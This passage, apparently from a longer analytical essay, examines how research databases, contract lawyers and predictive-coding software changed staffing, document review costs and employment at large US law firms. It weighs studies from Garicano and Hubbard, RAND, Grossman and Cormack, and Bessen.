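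A firm that fears losing such partners has a reason to limit its number of owners. Suppose 60 partners share a profit of $60 million, or $1 million each. If the firm moves 15 of them to salaries of $400,000, the other 45 share $54 million, or $1.2 million each. The firm's published profit per equity partner rises 20% without any extra work, which helps it keep its best-paid partners and attract others. Partners moved between the 200 highest-revenue firms 1,998 times in 2000 and 3,012 times about a decade later, according to Henderson. Each move adds a partner to the new firm without adding a beginner.

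The rankings appeared a few years before associates' share peaked. That is suggestive, but many other things changed in the 1980s.

Clients also influenced how firms staffed their work. Companies' growing legal departments took over some routine work and went to outside firms for expertise. Henderson says clients increasingly want senior lawyers without the juniors who used to come with them. The strongest figure for this is from a 2011 newspaper report that a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to pay for the work of first- and second-year associates, but a figure that recent is little evidence about 1988.

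Partners' own hours fit this account. Between 1985 and 2003, associates' billed hours stayed at about 1,850 a year, while those of partners 25 to 29 years out of law school rose from 1,538 to more than 1,700. With 1.5 associates per partner, demand leverage (associates' hours per partner hour) would fall from 1.80 to 1.63. If technology had mainly helped partners delegate, one would expect leverage to rise. Galanter and Henderson suspect that partners worked harder because they feared losing their equity.

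Computers contributed to these changes through accounting and billing rather than by doing legal work. Accounting software let managers compare profits by office, practice group and individual lawyer. Clients began asking for electronic bills in a standard format, which made it easy to compare firms on similar matters. Nobody has measured how much this mattered, but it is at least as plausible that computers changed the structure of firms this way as by speeding up research.

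### Did Lexis let partners supervise more associates?

The best evidence for the first half of the popular story comes from Garicano and Hubbard's *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (2016), which used confidential census records on law offices of all sizes from 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. Associates rose from 29% to 40% of the lawyers in these offices. The share of lawyers who were partners in offices without associates fell from about 30% to 20%.

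Firms were hiring more associates per partner while young lawyers were becoming relatively scarcer. The share of full-time private practitioners aged 35 or younger fell from 45% in 1980 to 35% in 1990. This is evidence against the idea that a surplus of cheap young lawyers caused the rise in associates per partner.

Garicano and Hubbard's explanation is that delegation became cheaper. A partner who works with associates applies her skill to their time as well as her own, but she loses time explaining the task and checking the result. They write the output of a partner of skill z with n associates as

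output = z × (n + 1)^θ

where θ lies between 0 and 1. If θ were 1, adding an associate would cost no coordination at all, and a team of two would produce twice what the partner produces alone. The lower θ is, the more of the team's time goes into coordination.

They couldn't observe θ directly, so they inferred it from hiring. A partner maximizing her income adds associates until the last one brings in what he costs. In the model, this makes θ equal to the cost of one more associate divided by revenue per lawyer. They estimated both for each office, with adjustments for overhead, and got an average θ of 0.57 in 1977, 0.63 in 1982, 0.66 in 1987 and 0.71 in 1992.

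If a partner could produce 100 units of work alone, the partner and one associate together would produce 100 × 2^0.57, or 148 units, in 1977 and about 164 in 1992. A partner with three associates would produce 220 units in 1977 and 268 in 1992.

The gains went mainly to the highest-paid lawyers. A lawyer at the 95th percentile earned 3.5 times as much as the median lawyer in 1977 and 4.8 times as much in 1992, while the median fell slightly, from $81,000 to $77,000 in 1992 dollars. Garicano and Hubbard attribute about 38% of that widening to changes in leverage. The rest came from increases in the value of top lawyers' own time.

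Lexis may have made delegating easier because an associate who didn't know where to start could run a search and let the results guide him instead of asking a partner. Word processors made it easier to combine several people's drafts, and email helped later, though few lawyers had a computer on their desk before the late 1980s.

Garicano and Hubbard tested the Lexis part using the order in which the service added state law. By November 1976 it covered eleven states, including New York, Ohio, California and Texas, and by 1982 it covered all fifty. If Lexis made delegation easier, the early states should have pulled ahead in leverage around 1982 and lost their lead afterward.

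The expected pattern does not appear across all offices, but it does appear among those with ten or more partners, which were the most likely to subscribe. Based on the published coefficients, θ at large offices in early states was about 3% higher than at large offices elsewhere in 1977, 10% higher in 1982 and 2% higher in 1987.

Garicano and Hubbard call this evidence suggestive and "not conclusive". The early states contain most of the biggest legal markets, and something else could have helped large offices there in 1982, which was also a recession year. They found the same pattern after allowing for offices in six big cities, which supports the Lexis explanation. But in 1992 large offices in the early states were ahead again, by about 7%, although Lexis had covered every state for a decade. If a gap of that size can open up without a difference in Lexis coverage, the one in 1982 might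 have too.

If Lexis caused the whole 1982 gap, it raised θ by about 7%. Average θ rose by about 25% over the fifteen years, so research databases would account for between a quarter and a third of the improvement in delegation, and only in larger offices. At the low end, they would account for none of it. I think the lower part of this range is more likely, because the effect is missing from the full sample and the one positive result rests on a single year.

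Easier delegation also stopped raising the number of associates per partner at about the time Henderson's peak would suggest. At the 95th percentile of lawyers ranked by leverage, a partner had 1.17 associates in 1977 and 1.67 in 1987. The figure was still 1.67 in 1992, although θ had kept rising.

The time that databases saved associates probably explains little of the fall in their share of lawyers after 1988. If associates did all of a firm's searching, it took 10% of their hours, and Lexis removed 80% of that time, a firm with 40 partners and 60 associates would need 55 associates. Their share would drop from 60% to 58%, but it actually dropped to 47%. Large firms had also been subscribing since the late 1970s, so most of the saving should have come while the share was still rising.

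### The layoffs of 2009

The 250 largest firms lost 5,259 lawyers, or 4% of their total, in the year to the fall of 2009, according to ABA Journal's *Top 250 Law Firms Collectively Shrank by 5,259 Lawyers*. Since 1978 the National Law Journal had recorded only two other declines, in 1992 and 1993, and neither was larger than 1%. In the 2009 decline, the number of associates fell by 8.7% and the number of staff lawyers and others outside the partnership by 8.9%, while the number of partners rose by slightly less than 1%.

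The 4% cut in lawyers followed a similar fall in business. Daily Journal's *Lawyer Head Count Drops With Demand* (2010) reports a survey of 193 large firms in which demand fell 4.1% and revenue 3.4% in 2009. The fall in demand is enough to explain the cut without any new software. Software also doesn't explain why juniors lost their jobs while partners kept theirs. The consultant Ward Bower said firms cut mainly "to preserve workloads for partners", who took over work that associates could have done.

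The figure of 5,259 is a net change, so it includes lawyers who left and were not replaced. ABA Journal's *BigLaw Laid Off More than 12,000 People in 2009* (2010) reports that 138 large firms, some of them British, laid off 4,633 lawyers and 7,563 other staff. Secretaries, paralegals and other support workers made up more than 60% of those who lost their jobs.

When hiring resumed, firms changed their mix of lawyers. Between 2010 and 2011 the 250 firms grew by 1.7%, but the number of associates fell another 1.3% and the "other" category, which includes staff lawyers, grew 17.2%. Firms still needed people to do much of the work and were finding cheaper lawyers for it.

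### Ribstein's prediction

Some observers expected much worse to follow the layoffs. Ribstein (2010) argued in *The Death of Big Law*, first circulated in 2009, that the recession had only exposed a business model that could not last.

He started from the idea that a large firm sells its reputation as well as its lawyers' time. Clients can't easily judge legal work, so they pay extra for a firm known for having good lawyers. That reputation lasts only while partners spend time choosing, training and checking their colleagues, but each partner can earn more in the short run by building up her own clients. Once partners suspect each other of doing this, the safest course for each is to leave and take her clients, and the firm can fall apart in months.

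Ribstein thought several trends were making this likelier. Companies' own lawyers could now judge quality themselves. Firms were hiring more associates than they could properly train, and hiring partners from elsewhere who had no loyalty to the firm. He also mentioned computerized research, which had reduced the advantage of size because a small firm could now search much the same material as a big one. The popular account instead credits computers with the growth of large firms.

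His best example was Thacher Proffitt & Wood, a New York firm that moved into structured finance, where a few partners could supervise many associates on routine work. It grew from 177 lawyers in 2003 to 350 in 2007, with six associates for each partner. The firm collapsed in December 2008, after the mortgage market failed.

Large firms as a group survived. The hundred highest-revenue firms averaged 820 lawyers in 2008, 806 in 2009 and 863 in 2011. Henderson, who largely agreed with Ribstein, pointed out that revenue per lawyer had been flat since 2007 and that much of the growth came from mergers. He thought managers wanted size as protection, because a firm of 900 can survive losing 30 partners more easily than a firm of 300 can.

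Later figures are harder to reconcile with Ribstein's prediction. *How did Big Law survive the "Death of Big Law"?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Excess of Democracy, counts 13 firms with revenue above $1 billion in 2011 and 50 in 2022. Inflation explains some of that increase, but not the growth in large firms' hiring of new graduates, from nearly 4,700 in the class of 2011 to more than 8,500 in the class of 2022. Ribstein seems to have been right that firms would rely more on leverage and on partners hired from rivals, but wrong that clients would stop paying for the result.

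The recovery looks larger, though, because it is measured from 2011, when hiring was low. By Henderson's count, firms with at least 250 lawyers hired about 6,100 graduates from the class of 2007 and 3,500 from the class of 2011. The blog's total for 2011 is higher, so it must include smaller firms. If hiring at the biggest firms grew in the same proportion as the blog's total, they hired about 6,300 graduates in 2022, roughly as many as before the crisis, even though their revenue had grown a great deal.

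## Electronic discovery, 1995 to 2015: more documents, contract lawyers and classification software

Large firms used to give document review to their most junior lawyers, who read a client's files to decide which documents the client had to hand over in a lawsuit and which it could withhold as privileged, such as confidential letters between client and lawyer. Lexis had saved only a small part of an associate's hours, but document review could fill all of them for months, so junior lawyers had much more to lose if clients found a cheaper way to do it. Between 1995 and 2015 clients cut the cost by using first contract lawyers and lawyers abroad, then software. Over the same years email greatly increased the amount to read.

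### More documents and new rules

A paper memo was kept in one or two filing cabinets, while an email left a copy with the sender and every recipient, and backup tapes might hold several more. As storage got cheaper, companies had less reason to delete them.

The BART lawsuit, in which Blair and Maron tested keyword searches, involved just under 40,000 documents. When the telephone company Verizon bought MCI in the mid-2000s, the Justice Department asked for documents bearing on the deal, and Verizon collected 2,319,346 of them from 83 employees (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010, *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*). That is about 28,000 documents per employee, and at that average two employees had more than the whole BART collection. Nearly a third of the items were duplicates.

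In American courts, the side that holds the documents normally pays to find and review them, so the side requesting them has little reason to ask for less. *Allocating the Costs of Discovery*, by the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), describes a company that estimated it would cost up to $9.75 million to answer a single request from its backup tapes. Discovery in most lawsuits cost far less. *Preservation Costs Survey Final Report* (Hubbard 2014) cites a federal study in which the median defendant spent $20,000 on discovery, but also an IAALS report that put the cost in a "midsize" case at $3.5 million.

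Amendments to the federal court rules in December 2006 named "electronically stored information" as something a party could demand and required the two sides to discuss it early in the case. They also excused a party from searching sources that were unduly burdensome or costly to reach, unless a judge ordered the search, and protected companies that lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of their computers.

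That protection did little to reassure companies. The research institute RAND (2011) interviewed lawyers at eight very large corporations and reported the results in a letter to the judges who draft the rules. The lawyers said their companies kept far more data than any lawsuit was likely to need, because the law on what to keep was unclear and a court might punish them for losing something. At one company, data preserved for lawsuits took up a third of the IT department's email resources.

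The amendments of December 2015 addressed both problems. Judges could already limit discovery when its burden outweighed its likely benefit, but the new text made proportionality part of the definition of what a party could demand. It also reserved the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the missing files were damaging, for parties that had meant to deprive the other side of the lost data.

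### From associates to contract lawyers

In *Search, Forward* (2011), the New York magistrate judge Andrew Peck attributed the change in how firms reviewed documents to economics and said its effect on quality was "beside the point". A contract lawyer could do the first pass for much less than a national firm charged for a first-year associate. Mondaq's *Using Contract Attorneys to Conduct Document Review* advised companies that they would still save money after paying the firm to train the contract lawyers and check their work.

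Robert Brooks worked as a temporary lawyer in Washington for four years, interviewed twenty of his colleagues, and wrote the first book about temporary lawyers, *Cheaper by the Hour* (2011). He traces the business to a handful of one-person agencies in New York and Washington in the 1980s. Law firms resisted at first, but by 2011 the agencies had revenue of $1.5 billion a year. If they charged between $35 and $50 an hour, that would pay for 30 to 43 million hours, the full-time work of roughly 17,000 to 24,000 lawyers. The 250 largest firms had about 60,000 associates that year, so this was a large workforce by the standards of big firms, though not every temporary lawyer reviewed documents.

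Brooks argues that firms split complex legal work into small tasks that took less skill, and that the lawyers who did those tasks lost control over their work. Most had not chosen the job for its flexibility, contrary to what some writers on professional temps had supposed. One lawyer described the job as "being a glorified data entry person". Global Legal Post's *Cheaper by the hour* reports that Brooks also found that people often struggled to leave the job. His sample was small and came from one city, and the colleagues who agreed to talk to him may have disliked the job more than most.

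David Lola, who began reviewing documents for the firm Skadden, Arps in North Carolina in 2012, said in a lawsuit that he earned $25 an hour and worked 45 to 55 hours a week. A first-year associate at a large firm then earned $160,000 a year, or about $86 per billed hour, assuming 1,850 a year. Lola was seeking overtime pay, which federal law does not guarantee to people practicing law. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a federal appeals court let the suit proceed because, by Lola's account, he had done only work that a machine could have done.

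### Where the money went

In 2012 RAND published *Where the Money Goes*, by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras. They asked eight very large companies, three of them in drugs and medical devices, to choose at least five cases each in which the company had handed over electronic documents, and got usable cost data for 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. Review typically took 73% of the money, processing (which includes converting files and removing duplicates) 19%, and collecting the files 8%. The shares may differ elsewhere because these companies volunteered and picked their own cases, but GW Law's *Discovery Cost Projections*, which draws on later studies, still puts review at about 68%.

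Law firms kept most of the document review business. Outside lawyers were the main expense in 45 of the 49 cases for which RAND had data on review. However, firms often staffed reviews with contract lawyers rather than associates.

CloudNine's *eDiscovery Trends*, a software vendor's summary of the full RAND report, puts the cost of review at about $14,000 per gigabyte. Verizon's collection averaged about 1,800 documents per gigabyte, and at that density review would cost almost $8 per document. An English model, UK Judiciary's *E-Disclosure Cost Models*, assumes more than 21,000 documents per gigabyte, which would reduce the cost to 65 cents. The costs companies reported for particular cases were closer to the higher figure. Verizon paid $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document, and the defendant in a 2012 discrimination suit estimated $5.

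The reader's wage was a small part of that cost: 50 cents a document, at $25 an hour and 50 documents an hour. The rest presumably covered reading slower than that rate, second readings to catch privileged documents, supervision, and the margins of agencies and law firms.

RAND saw little room for further savings on human readers. Rates for contract lawyers in the United States had probably stopped falling. English-speaking lawyers in India and the Philippines charged much less, but concerns about security, supervision and privilege limited their use. People could not read much faster. The highest claimed rate was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each, and in that time a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words and understand half of them. Pace and Zakaras thought that complaints would continue until review costs fell by about three quarters, and that the best hope was software that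 classified documents itself.

### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, is software that learns from lawyers' decisions on sample documents and classifies the rest. Suppose a company has collected one million documents for a discrimination suit and 50,000 of them are relevant, though nobody knows that yet.

The work starts with a coded sample. A lawyer who knows the case reads 2,400 documents chosen at random and marks each as relevant or not. If 120 of them are relevant, or 5%, the lawyer can estimate that about 50,000 in the whole collection are. The sample size comes from a standard formula for a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence:

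1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

Next, the software fits a statistical model to the lawyer's decisions. A common kind of model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document. It then turns the total, t, into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose every document starts at −3, and the model's weights are 2.1 for "maternity", 1.6 for "promotion" and −1.4 for "lunch". An email containing "maternity" and "promotion" totals 0.7 and scores 67. One containing "promotion" and "lunch" totals −2.8 and scores 6.

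Nobody has to think of the right search terms in advance. If relevant documents in the sample often mention an "unfortunate situation", the model gives that phrase a positive weight, which would have helped the searchers in the BART case. But the model can't weigh a phrase that isn't in any document the lawyers have read. So the lawyers read more documents, say seven batches of 500, and the software recalculates the weights after each batch.

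The software then ranks all million documents by score, and the lawyers choose a cut-off. The table gives invented but plausible results.

| Cut-off score | Documents above it | Relevant ones among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 48% | 80% |
| 50 | 70,000 | 38,000 | 76% | 54% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 23% |

With a cut-off of 50, lawyers read 70,000 documents and hand over the 38,000 relevant ones. Lowering it to 20 would find another 7,000 relevant documents, but lawyers would have to read 130,000 more documents at $5 each. That would cost $650,000, or about $93 for each extra relevant document, compared with about $9 for each relevant document above 50.

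Finally, the lawyers check what the software rejected by reading a random sample of 2,400 of the 930,000 documents below the cut-off. They should find about 31 relevant ones, which suggests that the software missed about 12,000 relevant documents and that recall is 76%. Because 31 is a small count, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 82%.

In all, the lawyers read 78,300 documents instead of a million. At 50 documents an hour, this takes about 1,600 hours instead of 20,000. That is less than one working year for one lawyer, compared with eleven years to read them all.

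Later versions of the software dropped the separate training stage. Cormack and Grossman (2015) describe one in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*. The lawyers start from a short query or a single relevant document, and the software uses each of their relevance decisions to choose what they read next. They stop when they have found substantially all the relevant documents.

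### Software against human readers

Teams of lawyers could disagree widely about which documents were relevant, although lawyers who distrusted the software usually assumed that a team reading every document would miss very little. Barnett and Godjevac (2011), two consultants at a software company, had seven teams with the same training and instructions review the same 28,000 documents, sorted into 12,000 groups. The teams marked between 23% and 54% of the groups relevant.

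Verizon gave Roitblat and colleagues its finished document review, which let them compare people with software. In that review, 225 lawyers had worked seven days a week for about four months to get through 1.6 million documents. OrcaTec (2010), Roitblat's company, describes them as contract lawyers. About two years later, two new teams of five experienced reviewers read a random sample of 5,000 documents. Two companies also ran their classification systems on the collection. Neither the new reviewers nor the companies saw the original decisions.

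| Compared with the original review | Agreement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 76% | 49% | 20% |
| Human team B | 72% | 54% | 18% |
| Software system C | 83% | 46% | 27% |
| Software system D | 84% | 53% | 29% |

The agreement column is misleading because the original review marked only about 10% of the sample as relevant, so a reader who marked every document irrelevant would have agreed with it about 90% of the time. Recall and precision are more useful measures. The software found about as many of the relevant documents as the human teams did, with fewer false alarms.

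All these figures treat the original review as correct, and it may have been poor. Patrick Oot, one of the three researchers and a senior Verizon litigator, decided the 1,487 documents on which the two new teams disagreed. If the resulting decisions are right, the sample contained 955 relevant documents, and the original review found 216 of them, or 23%. That review, which cost $13.6 million and covered every document, would then have done about as badly as the keyword searches in the BART case. But the new teams may simply have interpreted the request more broadly than the first lawyers did. Another weakness is that one of the two systems had learned partly from the decisions Oot helped to settle.

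Grossman and Cormack (2011) made a cleaner comparison in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. They used results from the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual exercise run by a US government standards institute. In 2009 its legal section used 836,165 emails and attachments from the failed energy company Enron. The organizers invented a lawsuit with seven requests for documents, which research teams could answer with any mix of software and reading. For each request, law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents. A senior lawyer then ruled on any of the reviewers' decisions that the teams disputed.

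Grossman and Cormack compared the reviewers with two of the teams, from the University of Waterloo and the company H5, on the five requests those teams had answered. The teams had read 1.9% of the documents on average.

| Subject of the request | Recall, software | Recall, reviewers | Precision, software | Precision, reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
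| Deals under an accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destroying documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Fantasy football | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

A low error rate is enough to cause the reviewers' 5% precision on the first request, because only about 2,500 documents in the collection were relevant to it. A reviewer who found 1,900 of them and wrongly marked 4% of the other 834,000 as relevant would have more than 33,000 false positives, so only about 5% of the marked documents would be relevant.

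Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of these to be plain mistakes and only 4% to be debatable. A reviewer had marked one of the documents irrelevant to the request about destroying documents, even though an employee wrote in it, "I'll be shredding 'till 11am".

The average gap in recall was small enough to be due to chance, while the gap in precision was not. Grossman and Cormack chose these two teams out of eleven because they seemed the most likely to beat human reviewers, and Cormack himself had worked on the Waterloo entry. The experiment therefore compares ordinary reviewers with software run by experts. A law firm using such software for the first time might do much worse.

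### Da Silva Moore

None of the eight companies RAND studied was using predictive coding for review, and at the end of 2011 Pace and Zakaras could find no publicized case in which anyone had. They suspected that law firms did not want to lose the revenue from review. But they thought the main obstacle was probably that no court had ruled on the method, and few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend it before a judge.

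Judge Andrew Peck, who had recommended predictive coding in *Search, Forward* four months earlier, issued the ruling in February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Five women had sued the advertising company Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. When MSL's lawyer first mentioned predictive coding, Peck replied, "You must have thought you died and went to Heaven".

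Both sides accepted the software but disagreed about how to use it. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at $5 each, or $200,000 in total. Peck rejected this limit because nobody could know how many important documents would fall outside the top 40,000 until the software had ranked them.

The procedure Peck approved followed the steps above. MSL's senior lawyers coded a random sample of 2,399 documents, the formula's 2,401 adjusted for the size of the collection. They added documents from keyword searches, including the plaintiffs' own keywords. MSL would then review at least 500 documents in each of seven rounds, and finally check 2,399 rejected documents. It agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it used, including those it had marked irrelevant. The most junior people had done most of the reading in traditional reviews, but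 Peck noted that no paralegals, staff lawyers or junior associates took part in the coding that trained the software.

The plaintiffs objected in writing that Peck had not required formal evidence that the method was reliable. Peck answered that the rules on expert evidence apply to what lawyers present at trial, not to how they search for documents. The plaintiffs also wanted to settle in advance how many missed documents would be too many. Peck preferred to wait and see what the missed documents were, since one damning email would matter more than several that added nothing.

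Peck approved the software because reading three million emails would have cost too much and keyword searches worked poorly. They missed relevant documents, as the BART test had shown, and returned many irrelevant ones. The word "training" alone had 165,208 hits. Peck also cited the Verizon and Enron experiments. Law360's *Pros And Cons Of Computer-Assisted Review* reported that the district judge upheld the ruling. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck called it settled law that courts would let a party use the method on its own documents.

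### Did cheaper review create more documents?

Some people argue that cheaper review only led parties to keep and demand more documents, leaving lawyers with as much to read as before.

Classification software cannot have caused the growth in documents before 2012, because hardly anyone was using it. Email, cheap storage and the fear of penalties that company lawyers described to RAND would have multiplied documents whatever the cost of review. Contract lawyers are harder to rule out as a cause, because firms began to use them widely in the same years that email spread.

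Under the proportionality rule, cheaper review can lead parties to demand more documents. The side that asks for documents doesn't pay for the review, so the main limit on its requests is the judge. A company that would have to read a million documents at $5 each can object that this costs $5 million. With software, the review in the example above costs about $390,000 plus the vendor's fee, which makes the objection much weaker.

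In the example, lawyers read about 8% of the collection, so the collection would have to grow nearly thirteenfold before they were reading as much as they used to. In Bessen's formula, this means a demand elasticity of one across a price drop of more than 90%. Growth that large seems unlikely, so lawyers probably spent fewer total hours on review in the cases where they used the software.

The evidence on spending is ambiguous. If software had cut review costs by three quarters and nothing else had changed, review's share of spending would have fallen from 73% to about 40%. A GW Law guide that follows costs up to 2020 puts the share at about 68%. It may have stayed high because there were more documents to review, because few parties used the software, or because collection and processing also became cheaper.

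Comparing large and small lawsuits would better test whether cheaper review increased demand. Email spread in both, but the software mainly helps in large ones, because lawyers have to read several thousand documents to train it, even for a small collection. If cheaper review increased demand, collections should have grown faster in large suits than in small ones after 2012. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would cover only about four years, because the 2015 amendments then gave judges a stronger basis for refusing large requests.

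## Predictions of lost legal jobs after 2011, and what happened

The New York Times published technology reporter John Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software" on March 4, 2011, soon after the layoffs of 2009 and a year before Judge Peck approved predictive coding. Scholars writing about automation in law were still citing it eight years later.

Markoff compared the cost of two document reviews. According to the extract in TaxProf Blog's post *NY Times*, five television studios involved in a government antitrust suit against CBS spent more than $2.2 million to examine six million documents in 1978. Much of the money went to lawyers and paralegals who worked for months. In January 2011, a Palo Alto company called Blackstone Discovery helped analyze 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000.

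That is about 37 cents a document in 1978 and less than 7 cents in 2011. Consumer prices more than tripled between those years, so the gap is wider after inflation. But the two prices probably cover different work. MSL expected to pay $5 for each document its lawyers reviewed in *Da Silva Moore*, and at that rate $100,000 would cover only 20,000 of Blackstone's 1.5 million documents. Either lawyers read about 1% of the collection, or someone else paid for the reading. The comparison shows that sorting documents had become very cheap, but it is weaker evidence of what the whole job cost.

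Markoff also quoted Mike Lynch, the founder of the software company Autonomy, whose forecast appears in e-Court's *Cheaper Software*. Lynch expected the U.S. legal sector to employ fewer people. He estimated that one lawyer could now do discovery work that had once required 500, and that the newest software could halve the number again.

A case reported three years later suggests a much smaller saving. Carrier Management's *Who needs an army of lawyers when you have a computer?* (2014) describes a team of lawyers who used classification software to get through 1.3 million documents in 600 hours. Reading them all at 100 documents an hour would have taken about 13,000 hours, so one lawyer did the work of about 22. The true ratio could be higher or lower, depending on how fast the lawyers would have read. At 50 documents an hour, it is 43 to one. Daniel Martin Katz, who taught legal analytics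 at Michigan State University, told the reporter that such work needed "fewer people than you used to need", and that the change would affect lawyers looking for a first job.

### What a 94% risk means

Two years after Markoff's article, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated a "probability of computerisation" for 702 occupations and concluded that about 47% of American employment was at risk. The probability was 94% for paralegals (AI Job Watch, *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*) and under 4% for lawyers (Los Angeles Review of Books, *Automating the Professions*).

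Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, went through 70 occupations and judged that a computer could do 37 of them entirely, given the equipment of the time and enough data. A statistical model learned from these labels, much as predictive coding learns from a lawyer's decisions on sample documents, and then scored the full list of occupations. The 94% score for paralegals is therefore the model's confidence that the job belongs with the 37, not the share of paralegals who will lose their jobs or the share of their tasks that a computer can do.

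A score like this leaves out whether the software would be worth buying, whether clients and judges would accept it, and how much more legal work clients would want at a lower price. Its accuracy also depends on the 70 labels. The 37 occupations included accountants and auditors, bank loan officers, and messengers and couriers. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, pointed out that none of them had yet been fully automated, so either the labels were wrong or something other than technical ability was preventing automation.

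The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, predicted that paralegal jobs would grow 18% through 2020. Two years later, ABA Journal's *Paralegal jobs being overtaken by technology, analysis reports* reported an Associated Press finding that technology was taking over much of paralegals' work. More than a decade after Frey and Osborne's paper, AI Job Watch put the number of paralegals at 367,220 and cited a newer Bureau forecast of almost no growth from 2023 to 2033.

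The occupation has survived, which is some evidence against a 94% chance of complete automation. The evidence isn't decisive because the score has no date, though critics usually read the paper as a forecast for about 2030.

Some later forecasts included lawyers. Axios quoted Miriam Nemeth, a labor lawyer, who thought everything from drafting contracts to legal research looked easy to automate. Axios put the number of lawyers, paralegals and legal assistants in the country at roughly a million.

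### More software and more jobs

James Bessen, whose formula links productivity to employment, disputed the pessimistic predictions in an article for The Atlantic. He used Census Bureau data to show that the United States had added more than 50,000 paralegals and legal-support workers since 2000, and about 250,000 lawyers. Jobs for paralegals and support workers had grown faster than the labor force as a whole, even as electronic discovery software became a billion-dollar business.

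These figures contradict the claim that the software had already emptied the profession, but they can't show whether it added jobs, removed them, or made no difference. Suppose a country had 200,000 paralegals in 2000 and 250,000 in 2015. If population and economic growth alone would have brought the number to 270,000, the software removed 20,000 jobs. If they would have brought it to only 220,000, the software added 30,000.

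The missing number is hard to estimate, for reasons given in a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of occupations that writers on automation had used as examples. A growing population buys more of most things, which usually raises employment even while productivity rises. Employers also give workers new tasks when software takes over old ones, which the Bureau illustrated with document review in legal jobs. The study compared job growth from 1999 with projections to 2029 and found little sign that losses in the chosen occupations were speeding up. That is evidence against a sudden break, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one program.

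Timing also weakens the link between software and legal employment. Lawyers hardly used classification software before 2012, so most of the growth Bessen counted came before it was in common use. The spread of email could have raised both software sales and legal employment without either causing the other.

A head count also ignores what kind of job people have. A lawyer who reviews documents for $25 an hour adds as much to the total as a first-year associate on $160,000. People who lost associate jobs and found temporary work would not lower the total.

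A later argument has the same problem. In *Rise of the Robot Lawyers?* (2019), Markovic took twenty years of steady growth in lawyers' employment and wages as evidence that the profession had benefited from new technology. The wage growth strengthens this evidence, because a flood of underemployed lawyers would tend to push wages down, but rising demand from companies could explain both trends. *Four Futures of Legal Automation* quotes an older version of the argument from Simkovic and McIntyre, who noted in 2014 that people had been predicting upheaval in law since the invention of the typewriter, and that lawyers had prospered anyway.

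### Bessen's comparison of occupations

Bessen's wider study is stronger evidence because it compares occupations with each other instead of following one. It covers detailed American occupations from 1980 to 2013. He roughly measured automation in each by the share of workers who used a computer. That share has a correlation of 0.45 with government experts' ratings of how automated each job was.

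Occupations that used computers more grew faster. At the average level of computer use, the difference was about 1.7% a year, or 18% over a decade. This held even in routine and mid-wage occupations, where one might expect computers to eliminate the most jobs.

Part of that growth came at the expense of other workers, since an occupation grew more slowly when other people in its industry used computers more. After allowing for this, Bessen found a net gain of only 0.45% a year. Well-paid occupations tended to gain jobs and badly paid ones to lose them. His clearest example is desktop publishing, which let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, so publishers needed more designers and fewer typesetters.

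Law firms may have gone through something similar when lawyers began typing their own documents. Bessen's legal totals include no separate count of legal secretaries, so they could rise even if secretaries were losing work. Separate yearly counts of lawyers, paralegals and legal secretaries, starting before firms bought the software, would help check this.

Bessen also found that computers almost never removed a whole occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he attributed the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, mainly to automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. In most jobs, machines took over some tasks, and employment then depended on how much more customers bought and whether the work moved to another occupation.

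His results are correlations. Firms may buy computers first for the jobs they already plan to expand, and prosperous occupations may be better able to afford them. The study makes it unlikely that computers caused large overall job losses between 1980 and 2013, but it can't establish that electronic discovery created jobs for paralegals.

### Where 95% against 51% came from

In his Atlantic article, Bessen wrote that software in one study had found 95% of the relevant documents and humans only 51%. The human figure is similar to the 49% and 54% that the two new teams found in the Verizon test, but the software figure is unusually high. The two systems in the Verizon test found about half of the relevant documents, and the best result on any single request in Grossman and Cormack's comparison was 87%.

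The likeliest source is a study that few people have seen. Patrick Oot, Anne Kershaw and Herbert Roitblat, who ran the Verizon test, also wrote a law review article about it. In a footnote, Oot, Kershaw and Roitblat (2010), in *Mandating Reasonableness in a Reasonable Inquiry*, mention that Kershaw had earlier compared human review with an automated process and had not made the study public. The automated process reduced the chance of missing a relevant document by as much as 90%. Bessen's software missed 5% and his humans missed 49%, and

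1 − 5/49 ≈ 0.90

The match is close, but it doesn't prove that this was his source. If it was, outsiders can't examine the collection, reviewers or definition of relevance used in the test that produced the 95%.

Markoff's article contained a similar figure. A former chemical company lawyer named Herr used software to recheck work his colleagues had done in the 1980s and 1990s, and found that they had been only 60% accurate. "Accurate" could refer to recall or only to how often the software and the lawyers agreed, which was a misleading measure in the Verizon test. The Sedona Conference's *Best Practices Commentary on the Use of Search and Information Retrieval Methods* (2007), written by lawyers and people from legal consulting and service firms, was more cautious, calling the relative merits of human and automated review "very much an open matter of debate". The published tests since then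 favor software, but by a smaller margin than 95 to 51.

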